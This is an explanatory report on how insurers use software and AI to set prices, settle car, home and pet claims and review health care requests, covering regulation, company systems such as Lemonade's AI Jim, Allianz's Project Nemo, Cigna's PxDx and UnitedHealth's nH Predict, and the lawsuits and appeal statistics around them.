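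State regulators review the formula. Insurance rates generally may not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In many states, a car insurer must get its base rate and factors approved before it uses them. In others, it files them and the regulator can object later. A regulator's actuary may ask for the claims data that justify the 1.40 factor for an accident. Once the formula is in force, however, software calculates each price, ordinarily without human review.

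Staff cannot simply change the price either, because an insurer generally has to charge what its filed formula produces. An agent may correct the mileage but may not take $200 off because the accident sounded like bad luck. Insurance law largely rules out overriding a filed rate so that customers with the same facts pay the same price. Lenders have more freedom to override a credit score, though bank examiners worry when they do it too often. Insurers have more discretion over whether to offer a policy at all, but some car insurers use AI to automate that decision too, or plan to, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026).

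### Driving data from phones and cars

Many insurers offer to adjust the price according to how a customer drives. A phone app, a device plugged into the car or the car's own internet connection records data such as distance, speed, hard braking and late-night driving. Software uses this data to calculate a score, which it converts into one more factor in the price. For the driver in the example, a factor of 0.90 would lower the price from $1,197 to $1,077, and a factor of 1.20 would raise it to $1,436.

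Monitoring lets the insurer measure driving directly and rely less on facts such as credit history. It may also change how people drive. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers in a large American insurer's voluntary programme became about 30% safer while they were being monitored. But the sensors don't record why something happened, so a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child looks the same in the data as one who was following too closely. A phone app may also record a trip on which the customer was a passenger.

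Some drivers did not know that anyone was collecting the data. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that insurance for Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet, had gone up by 21% in 2022. An agent told him that a file at the data broker LexisNexis was one reason. The file used data from General Motors and listed 640 trips that he and his wife had taken, with times, distances and hard braking. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement that bars the carmaker from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that charges more because of a consumer report has to tell the customer which company supplied it, and the customer can then get a copy and dispute mistakes.

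### Aerial images and home insurance renewals

Home insurers used to send an inspector to check the state of a roof, which was too expensive to do every year. They can now buy images taken from planes, drones or satellites. Image-recognition software scans them for missing shingles, stains, overhanging branches or a trampoline in the garden, and some suppliers turn the results into a property score. The insurer decides how to respond to a low score, and can send an inspector, ask the owner to make repairs or refuse to renew the policy.

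Even an accurate model can produce many false alarms when most roofs are sound. Suppose 500 of 10,000 insured homes have a bad roof. A model that catches 90% of the bad roofs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will flag 925 homes, of which 475 have good roofs. By inspecting only those 925, the insurer can find most of the bad roofs with less than a tenth of the visits needed to inspect every home. But if it refuses to renew all 925 policies, more than half of those customers lose their insurance by mistake.

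In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the insurer CSAA had dropped Cindy Picos of northern California because aerial photographs showed that her roof had reached the end of its life. CSAA would not let her see the photographs. Picos paid for an independent inspection, which found that the roof would last about ten more years, but CSAA refused to reconsider.

The inspector Picos hired could have been wrong, and one case can't show how often insurers make such mistakes. But an owner who can't see the photograph can't tell whether it is old or shows a neighbour's house, or whether a shadow was mistaken for damage. Regulators may face a similar obstacle. In an NAIC survey, about 16% of home insurers said they used outside data or models under contracts that limited what they could disclose to regulators reviewing their rates.

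### Do prices that follow risk discriminate?

Critics say that insurance pricing formulas, like mortgage software, can leave out race and still pass on the effects of past discrimination, because they use facts such as credit history, neighbourhood and roof condition. Insurance scores based on credit history have drawn this criticism for decades, and a few states, including California and Hawaii, don't allow them in car insurance.

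Insurers reply that prices must follow risk. If the law forbids them to use a fact that predicts claims, low-risk customers pay more so that high-risk customers can pay less. Some low-risk customers may then buy less cover or move to an insurer that has found another way to identify them.

The Federal Trade Commission tested part of this argument in a 2007 report to Congress on car insurance. It found that the scores predicted claims both within and across racial groups. Black and Hispanic customers were much more likely to have low scores. Adding scores to a pricing model raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by about 10%. The increase was still about 9% when the commission controlled for race, ethnicity and income, which suggests that only a small part of the effect came from the score acting as a substitute for race. Consumer groups disputed the report because insurers had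 supplied the data and outsiders could not examine it.

The report supports the insurers' view that the scores predict claims, but it doesn't settle whether the prices are fair. A score can predict claims accurately and still penalise someone whose credit suffered because of a hospital bill. Traditional insurance law mostly requires that customers with the same expected costs pay the same price, so it usually allows predictive factors. Critics want the law to consider the effect on groups as well.

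### The NAIC bulletin

The NAIC's main response is a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which it adopted on December 4, 2023 (NAIC, 2026). Each state can issue the bulletin to the insurers it supervises. Under it, insurers should keep a written programme for their AI systems, covering everything from product design to claims, and make senior managers accountable to the board for it. They should also keep records that an examiner can inspect, including records on models bought from other firms.

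The bulletin adds little to what the law already forbids. It tells insurers to reduce the risk of an "adverse consumer outcome", which it defines as a decision that breaks existing insurance standards. An insurer can therefore comply and still use credit history wherever a state allows it. Cole and colleagues think the bulletin needs firmer guidance on matters such as how often to test a model and what to tell a customer after an unfavourable decision.

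By one count, 24 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, had adopted the NAIC bulletin by August 2025. In April 2026 an NAIC representative said that about half the states had adopted it in full or in part (Hilton, 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*).

Twelve states, including California and Florida, spent much of 2026 trying out a common set of questions for regulators to ask insurers about their AI systems, data and testing. The states planned to consider a final version at their fall meeting, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). The questions do not produce a rating or certification. While preparing the trial, regulators were still discussing whether to include generalized linear models, according to the law firm Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. Leaving them out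 would exempt many of the formulas insurers use to set car insurance prices.

### Colorado's law on external data

Colorado went further in 2021 with Senate Bill 21-169, which covers the outside data that insurers use to supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors, and the algorithms that process it. An insurer breaks the law if the data or model correlates with race or another protected trait and leads to disproportionately bad results for people with that trait, beyond what their losses and costs can reasonably justify.

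Suppose a purchased score raises the average premium of Black customers by 10%, while their expected claims are 6% higher. The law would allow the part of the increase that reflects the higher claims, and the insurer would be accountable for the rest. The NAIC bulletin does not specifically require anyone to compare the premium increase with the difference in expected claims.

The law takes effect through detailed rules for each kind of insurance. According to Cole and colleagues, Regulation 10-1-1 has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. It requires them to check whether their outside data and models discriminate by race and to correct any unfair discrimination they find. The insurer remains responsible even if the model belongs to a supplier. The regulation does not cover home insurers, so it does not apply to a property score that a Colorado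 insurer buys to decide on renewals.

Most insurers don't record their customers' race, so the test is hard to carry out. In 2023, Colorado's insurance division published a draft rule that would have required life insurers to estimate race from names and addresses, then investigate further if approval rates differed between racial groups by five percentage points or more. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals, but they can reveal a large gap among thousands of applicants.

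## Car and home insurance claims paid by software

When a customer makes a claim, the insurer has to decide whether the policy covers the loss, whether to believe the customer and how much to pay. Adjusters used to make all these decisions. Software now makes them for many small claims, sometimes in seconds.

### From report to payment

Lemonade, an American insurer founded in 2015 that sells mainly through its app and website, publicised an early example of a claim paid by software. In December 2016 a customer reported the theft of a $979 parka to the company's claims bot, AI Jim. According to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Boasts Claims Settlement Speed Record, AI Jim Answers Questions* (2017), the software compared the claim with the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved the claim and sent payment instructions to the bank, all in three seconds.

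A claim starts with the customer's report, which insurers call the first notice of loss. The customer says what happened and when, and uploads evidence such as receipts. Lemonade also asks the customer for a video explaining the claim.

The software checks the policy mostly by applying written rules. It looks up whether the policy was in force on the day of the loss and whether it covers that kind of loss. It then subtracts the deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays.

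Before paying a claim for a dented car, an insurer needs an estimate of the repair cost. In photo-based estimating, the customer sends pictures of the car, and an image-recognition model trained on earlier claims identifies the damaged parts and how severe the damage is. The software then decides whether to repair or replace each part and adds up the cost of parts, labour and paint. If a new bumper costs $450 and takes five hours to fit and paint at $70 an hour, the estimate is $800. With a $500 deductible, the insurer pays $300.

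Photographs don't show what is behind the bumper. Suppose a repair is estimated at $800 from photographs and the customer has a $500 deductible, so the insurer pays $300. If a garage then takes off the bumper and finds a broken parking sensor that costs $400, the repair costs $1,200 and the insurer owes $700. The estimate was one-third too low, but the payment was less than half of what the insurer owed, because the deductible stays the same. The garage can ask the insurer for the difference, but a customer who takes the $300 and puts off the repair may never learn about the sensor.

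A fraud score measures how closely a claim resembles earlier fraudulent ones. It might reflect how recently the customer bought the policy, or whether another claimant uses the same bank account. If the score is below a cut-off and the amount is small, the software pays the claim. Otherwise, it refers the claim to an employee.

### What Lemonade's 55% counts

Lemonade reported in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, that roughly 55% of its claims were automated at the end of that year. It describes these claims as processed instantly or nearly so "from start to finish". In 2020 the share was about a third. Lemonade's bot took the first report of 96% of claims at both dates, so all of the growth came from automating later steps.

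The 55% covers every kind of insurance Lemonade handles claims for, and pet insurance is the largest. Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q4 Net Loss of $21.7M as Customer Count Grows* (2026) reports that pet policies brought in $439 million of the company's $1.24 billion in yearly premiums at the end of 2025, and car policies about $187 million. Lemonade says it pays many simple theft claims and standard pet claims almost instantly, while some property damage and liability claims take longer. The automated share for car and home claims is therefore probably below 55%.

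As with loans, software's share of claims is probably much smaller by value than by number. If software settled 55 of every 100 claims at an average of $150, and the other 45 averaged $3,000, it would account for about 6% of the money paid.

Software also assigns the claims that staff handle, based on each employee's specialty, workload and schedule. It then shows the employee instructions for the next steps, alerts about suspicious activity and, when it can determine this, whether the policy covers the loss.

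### Whether Lemonade's software may refuse a claim

Lemonade has given different accounts of whether its software can decline claims. In an early blog post, it wrote that its algorithms decided only whether to handle a claim automatically, and that the bot would either pay or call in a person. But as it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2020, the company told the securities regulator that the bot settled about a third of claims by "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

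In May 2021, Lemonade tweeted that it looked for "non-verbal cues" of fraud in customers' videos, and critics feared that its software was judging people's honesty from their faces. Lemonade (2021) denied this and wrote, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." It said that AI is not deterministic and can be biased against some communities. A spokesperson told Fortune (2021) that the tweet had been wrong. The company said it used facial recognition only to flag people who filed claims under several identities, and that human investigators reviewed those claims.

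Another statement from the company explains how both accounts could be true. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2021), a site critical of the company, Lemonade said that it does not let artificial intelligence decide to reject a claim but that its bot may reject one "based on rules". Its finance chief, Tim Bixby, gave two examples in Claims Journal's *Lemonade’s Tweet About AI-Driven Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021): a policy that has not yet taken effect and a loss smaller than the deductible. In its report for 2025, the company still says that the bot often pays or declines claims within seconds.

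Lemonade's software refuses some claims, and the company's promise covers only refusals by what it calls AI. A refusal under a written rule is still an automated decision, like one under a lender's knockout rule. It is easier to check than a model's prediction, since anyone can confirm without an adjuster that a $200 loss is less than a $250 deductible. But a customer who mistakenly enters a date before the policy started may be refused. A rule can also depend on a model. If an insurer's image model values a dent at $480 and the deductible is $500, the rule refuses the claim, and that refusal is wrong if the repair would actually cost more than $500.

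### Allianz's Project Nemo

The German insurer Allianz has built a claims system from AI agents. It launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled when bad weather cut the power. These claims arrive in large numbers after a storm, when staff are busy with damaged houses, and they used to take four days or more. In Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the company describes seven agents:

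| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Planner | Starts the process and receives the proposed payout |
| Cyber | Oversees data security |
| Coverage | Checks that the policy covers the spoiled food |
| Weather | Checks for a weather event that matches the claim |
| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud |
| Payout | Calculates the amount |
| Audit | Reviews the process and writes a summary for an employee |

In Allianz's example, a customer in Adelaide loses A$250 of food in a 20-hour power cut and files a claim online. The claim reaches an employee for final review in less than five minutes, and the employee decides whether to pay.

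Allianz reports that Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* gives the change as from around seven days to less than one. In April 2026, its subsidiary Allianz Australia (2026) wrote more cautiously that the system "has the potential to reduce" the average time. These figures all come from the company, and they measure the customer's wait rather than the employee's review.

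An employee signs off on every payout, and experienced claims handlers deal with possible refusals. Allianz says it trains staff to challenge the software agents' recommendations and managers compare those recommendations with how the claims turned out. But the employee receives a summary written by one of the agents. If the weather agent checked the wrong suburb, the summary may still look consistent, and the employee would have to open the weather record to notice the error.

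In German pet insurance, by contrast, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, without requiring a signature on each one. Software reads the vet's invoice, compares details such as the date and policy number with the company's records, and refers uncertain cases to staff. Allianz says its AI is subject to "human-in-the-loop oversight", meaning that designated people monitor the system and can intervene. For the automated pet claims, they don't approve each payment, an arrangement better described as a human on the loop. Claim size doesn't explain the difference between the two systems, since a vet's bill can easily exceed the price of the food in a fridge. Allianz may be more careful with AI agents because they are new. It is now exploring them for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage.

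### Why software pays and people refuse

Claims systems are commonly designed so that software can pay a claim but only a person can refuse one. Nemo is stricter because a person also approves payments, while Lemonade's rules let software refuse some claims.

The main reason for automatic payment is that checking a small claim can cost more than it saves. Suppose an employee's check costs $15, 3% of claims are invalid and the employee would catch all of them:

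| Size of claim | Expected loss if the insurer pays without checking | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $7.50 | $15 |
| $500 | $15 | $15 |
| $5,000 | $150 | $15 |

The insurer is better off paying claims below $500 without checking them. A fraud score lets it adjust that limit for each claim. If 0.5% of claims with a given score are invalid, the limit rises to $3,000, and if 20% are invalid, it falls to $75.

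This calculation doesn't justify automatic refusals. An honest customer who is wrongly refused may complain to the regulator, sue or switch to another insurer, and paying $250 too easily doesn't carry those risks. In Europe, a refusal can also fall outside the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions if an employee really makes the decision.

Automating claims can save insurers a lot of money. Lemonade's claims-handling costs fell from 13% to 7% in the three years to the third quarter of 2025, while the number of claims grew more than 2.5 times, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability*. Lemonade's investor updates give a record low of 5% for the second quarter of 2026. Insurers usually state this ratio as a share of premiums, and many larger ones report around 9%. Higher premiums lower the ratio too, so automation may not explain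 the whole fall. But Lemonade also says the cost of handling one pet claim fell from $65 to $14.

### Low offers, delays and fraud flags

Requiring a person to make any decision to refuse a claim doesn't protect claimants from offers that are too low. In the bumper example, the software pays $300 when the insurer owes $700, and the insurer records the claim as approved. No employee looks at it unless the customer objects, and a customer who gets the money within a minute may not think to ask a garage for a second estimate.

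Low offers for cars too badly damaged to be worth repairing have led to large lawsuits. The insurer pays the value of such a car, which it can estimate from the advertised prices of similar cars. State Farm, a large American insurer, lowered those prices by a "typical negotiation adjustment", which assumes that buyers bargain. A 5% adjustment on a $14,000 car would reduce the payment by $700.

On April 24, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 10–7 that about 90,000 Tennessee policyholders could not challenge the adjustment in a class action (Bongat, 2026, *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations*). The court held that State Farm had a right to show that it had paid individual customers the market value of their cars (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action*). It did not decide whether the offers were fair. But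 few owners will hire a lawyer over $700, so a formula that takes a little from each customer may be hard to challenge even if it is wrong. Two months before the appeals court's ruling, a federal court in North Carolina let a proposed class action over similar complaints go ahead (Patti, 2026, *State Farm Unit Can't Escape Undervalued Vehicle Dispute*).

Involving an adjuster doesn't necessarily prevent the misuse of claims software. *Protecting Policyholders as AI Developed for Insurance Claims Handling* (2024), published by a law firm that represents policyholders, argues that the insurer Allstate misused Colossus, a program it used to value claims, even though human claims handlers operated it.

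When software flags a claim as possible fraud, it can hurt an honest customer before anyone decides the claim. The customer may have to find more receipts, answer an investigator's questions and wait weeks for money to fix a leaking roof. If the insurer then pays in full, it records the claim as approved by a person, even though the software's flag caused the delay.

### The lawsuit over State Farm's sorting of claims

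Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 over this kind of sorting. She said that after hail damaged her house, the company repeatedly delayed its assessment, made her provide extra information and declined to pay for part of the damage. According to Courthouse News, she also alleged in her complaint that the unrepaired roof leaked into her kitchen and two bathrooms during the delay.

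The lawsuit alleges that State Farm uses algorithms to separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones, and that they send Black homeowners' claims through a slower process more often. It relies on a New York University research centre's survey of more than 800 State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states. NPR Illinois (2022) reported that, by the lawsuit's figures, State Farm was 39% more likely to ask Black homeowners than White homeowners for more information. If the company asked 36 of every 100 White claimants, it would ask 50 of every 100 Black claimants. State Farm replied that the suit "does not reflect the values we hold".

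Even if the survey is accurate, it doesn't show that software caused the gap in treatment. Adjusters could have decided on their own to ask Black customers for more paperwork, or the two groups might have made different kinds of claims.

In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed parts of the case against State Farm but let the main claim of discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act continue. She wrote that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so her ruling is not a finding that State Farm discriminated.

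In February 2024, neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any of the alleged software tools existed, according to an order by another judge, Sunil Harjani, in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. Harjani wrote that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure" either, so he told the two sides to start by identifying the tools. State Farm wanted to limit the search to machine learning and AI, but Harjani found that too narrow because it could miss other algorithms that sort claims.

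He left statistical data on claims for a second phase. The plaintiffs would need such data to compare how State Farm treated Black and White customers with similar damage, and to determine whether any difference began with the software's sorting or with the adjusters. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel it to hand over more evidence. As of February 19, 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence. The court had not decided whether other policyholders could join as a class, or whether State Farm had discriminated against anyone.

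## Health insurers' software for approving and refusing care

Car and home insurers commonly let software pay small claims and leave refusals to people. Health insurers say that their software may likewise approve a treatment, but that a doctor makes any decision to refuse it on medical grounds. Patients have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest American insurers, alleging that software in effect made those refusals.

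An insurer can check a treatment before the patient gets it, through prior authorization, or afterward, through claims review, when the doctor or hospital sends the bill. If the insurer refuses prior authorization, the patient may go without the treatment. If it refuses a claim, the patient may have to pay the bill. In both cases the insurer asks whether the plan covers the treatment and whether it is medically necessary, meaning that it suits the patient's condition by accepted medical standards.

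Software can do several parts of this work:

- It approves requests that meet the insurer's written criteria, with no action by staff.
- It compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and picks out pairs that the insurer's policy doesn't cover.
- It predicts how long a patient will need care, such as the number of days in a nursing facility.
- It drafts the letter that gives the reasons for a refusal.

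Some insurers also use AI before a member requests treatment. Sun Life uses it to find members with cancer and other costly conditions and direct them to clinical trials, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026).

Many of the disputes concern Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run plans under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Many of these insurers hire technology firms to make prior authorization decisions, according to the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) note in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that algorithms can give patients faster access to care, but also point to reports of wrongful refusals.

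### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is Cigna's system for reviewing claims for certain tests and treatments. Cigna's coverage policies list the diagnoses that make each one medically necessary, and the software compares each bill with the list. Suppose a policy covers a vitamin D test for patients with osteoporosis. Cigna pays if the bill includes the code for osteoporosis. If the only code is for tiredness, the software sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, as a proposed refusal.

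In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without reading them. Patients sued in California that year. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' accounts, the plaintiffs allege that doctors signed refusals in batches without looking at individual patients, and they cite ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds per claim on average.

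Cigna calls the figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and approved the refusal only if they agreed with it. Cigna says they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical research. It also says PxDx sped up the approval of necessary care.

Much of the dispute is about whether these cases require a doctor's judgment. If the policy rules out the test for every patient with that diagnosis, reading the medical record would change nothing, and the doctor's signature adds little to the policy. But a bill contains little information about the patient. The doctor who ordered the vitamin D test may have suspected osteoporosis and entered only the symptom. Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a refusal on appeal if they received information showing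 that the test was necessary. So some patients have to appeal before a doctor at Cigna sees the facts that decide their case.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit continue because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and broke California's law against unfair competition. Drozd dismissed the claim for the benefits themselves, and he dismissed three of the six plaintiffs for lack of standing. Cigna interprets the ruling to mean that nothing in the patients' plans forbids a system like PxDx.

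One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the plaintiffs until October 29 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and Cigna until January 11, 2027, to respond. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. No trial has yet tested the 1.2-second figure or Cigna's account of the reviews.

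### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict, the software in the UnitedHealth case, makes a prediction, whereas PxDx applies a list. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, developed it for patients who leave hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) writes that the software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

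Such an estimate can help a nursing facility plan a discharge, but if the insurer treats it as a limit, it harms patients who need longer care, even when it is right on average. Suppose ten similar patients need 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 24, 30 and 34 days of care. A prediction of 20 days matches their average exactly. But if the insurer stops paying after 20 days, three of them lose a total of 28 days of care that they need.

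Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and another family filed a lawsuit alleging that the company used software called nH Predict in place of doctors to end such payments.

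According to Potter's account of internal documents obtained by the news site STAT, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day projection would leave a margin of about five hours. If it applied to an employee's average, the employee would have to offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one. In either case, the projection could become a limit, because even employees who were free to depart from it might have a strong reason not to.

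UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is only a guide and does not make final coverage decisions, YouGov reported. In court, the company has called the idea that the tool makes coverage determinations a "faulty premise". It also showed that naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, which leaves skilled nursing facilities.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, made a similar distinction in February 2024. It told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could use software to help predict a patient's length of stay but could not end care on the prediction alone. The court in the UnitedHealth lawsuit has to decide nearly the same question, whether the company ended care on that basis, although the suit's legal basis is narrower.

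Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but he let the breach of contract claims continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth followed its plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the patients got past the first stage largely because the insurer had promised them a human decision, and they did not have to show that the software was inaccurate.

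In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended when care should end, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) does not cover the tool's source code, data or rules, so the plaintiffs may learn what managers told employees to do with a prediction but be unable to test how good the predictions were. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage.

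Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge wholly or partly granted six of the seven categories of request. UnitedHealth had earlier tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused.

By August 2026 the plaintiffs were seeking compensation for the extra premium that customers paid because they expected doctors to review their claims. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that courts may not second-guess rates filed with a regulator, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to present their experts on whether the case should become a class action (*Order Amending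 Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether nH Predict had replaced anyone's judgment. Humana, which also used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

### The Senate's figures on care after hospital

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published figures on how often Medicare Advantage insurers refuse requests for post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS, which owns Aetna, refused requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall refusal rates, and Humana did so at more than 16 times its overall rate.

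The magistrate judge in the nH Predict case cited the Senate report as showing that UnitedHealthcare's refusals "more than doubled" after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. She treated this as a reason to let the plaintiffs see older documents and did not rule on what caused the increase. The Senate's figures are much better evidence that refusals rose than that an algorithm caused the rise. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but it would also fit a decision by managers to tighten the criteria, with or without new software. The first figure may also be unusually low, because insurers relaxed some of their checks in 2020 in response to the pandemic.

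### Why reversals on appeal don't give the error rate

The 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 refusals would not have been reviewed again.

Better data exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Xu (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

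Out of every 1,000 refusals, then, about 115 led to an appeal and about 93 changed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate among all 1,000 depends on the 885 that nobody appealed:

| Share of the 885 that were wrong | Wrong refusals in total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 9% |
| 20% | 270 | 27% |
| 80.7%, as among the appeals | 807 | 81% |

The appeal figures are consistent with every row. Patients with a strong case probably appeal more often, which would make the true rate lower than 81%. But very ill people, or those with no family to help, may be the least able to appeal, however strong their case. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, because the doctor may have sent a missing test result only with the appeal.

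In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department estimated the error rate directly from a random sample of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, far below the four in five that the appeals seem to suggest. Even at that rate, 4.1 million refusals a year would include more than 500,000 wrong ones. The sample covered all kinds of care, and the review did not test nH Predict, whose error rate could be much higher or lower.

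Newer figures also show few appeals and many reversals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* covers standard requests in 2025, the first year for which insurers had to publish their own numbers. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12%, insurers running Medicaid plans for people on low incomes refused 14%, and insurers on the federal marketplace refused 18%. Between 43% and 67% of appeals succeeded, depending on the type of plan, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*. The 12% for Medicare Advantage comes from different data than the 7.7% for 2024, so the difference isn't evidence of a rise.

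### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has mostly paid for treatment without requiring doctors to get approval first. In 2023, services needing prior authorization made up less than 1% of its spending on outpatient and doctors' services, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a six-year trial of wider checks called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model.

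The pilot covers 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or waste, or of little benefit. In each state, one technology company handles the requests for prior authorization, according to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025). A doctor may skip the request and treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

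The companies' software can approve a request, but CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary, at the company's expense, or provide the treatment and bill Medicare. If Medicare refuses to pay, the usual appeals are available, according to the law firm Katten.

#### How the companies earn money

Doctors and patient groups object most to how CMS pays the companies that do the reviews. The companies' only payment is a share of the spending that Medicare avoids. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the avoided spending is the number of requests that Medicare did not pay for, multiplied by the average past payment for that service in the region. A company earns nothing from a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and gets approval within 120 days, or if the patient wins an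 appeal.

Suppose a company earns 10% of each payment it prevents, and the average payment is $1,000. A careful company makes 70 refusals that stand and earns $7,000. A harsher one makes 100 that stand, including 30 mistakes that nobody challenges, and earns $10,000. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, CMS cuts the pay of companies with low quality scores by 5% to 10%. Even after a 10% cut, the harsher company would earn $9,000.

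CMS can also withhold all payment or end a contract for poor performance, which is a more serious threat. But CMS has to notice the mistakes first, and few patients appeal. The clinician who reviews the refusals is part of the safeguard against this incentive but works for the company that benefits from it.

#### Results in the first year

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when it was supposed to decide within three. It took responsibility for the backlog and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent out blank or incomplete letters.

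EFF found one request in the records that had waited 83 days. In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

The pilot also delayed care. In an April survey by their trade association, hospitals in Washington said patients were waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that had previously taken about two weeks from start to finish. Only 16 hospitals took part, and the letters from CMS do not show what happened to individual patients.

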